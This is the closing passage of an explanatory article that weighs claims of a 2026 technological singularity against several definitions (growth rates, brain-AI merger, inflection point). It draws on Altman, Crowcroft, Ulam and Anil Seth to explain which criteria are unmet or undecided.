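| Kurzweil (2024) | People connect their brains to AI and gain vastly more intelligence | Not met |
| Prediction horizon | Useful forecasts reach less and less far ahead | Not shown |
| Growth modes | Output doubles in weeks or months | Not met |
| New level of organisation | A new system controls what its human members do | Undecided |
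| Inflection point | Progress peaks and then slows | Undecided |

The definition in the first row gives the declarations their strongest support, and it is closer to what Altman's essay claimed than to what most reporters took him to mean. Crowcroft objects that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. If that is enough for a singularity, one has been under way for most of human history, so anyone who relies on this definition has to say how fast the acceleration must be.

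Ulam wrote that progress "gives the appearance of approaching" a singularity, and in 2026 it looked that way to a great many people. That appearance does not show that the break he described has begun. Altman himself expects people in the 2030s to live much as they do now in the ways that matter most.

The undecided rows differ in what would settle them. Better measurements won't show whether billions of people and their AI systems form a superhuman mind until someone specifies what would distinguish such a mind from a busy network. Confirming an inflection point, where the rate of progress peaks, only requires waiting until the slowdown has lasted for a while. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. That is true of an inflection point, but it would not be true of a machine that could outperform everyone at everything,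 because people could recognise that by competing with it.
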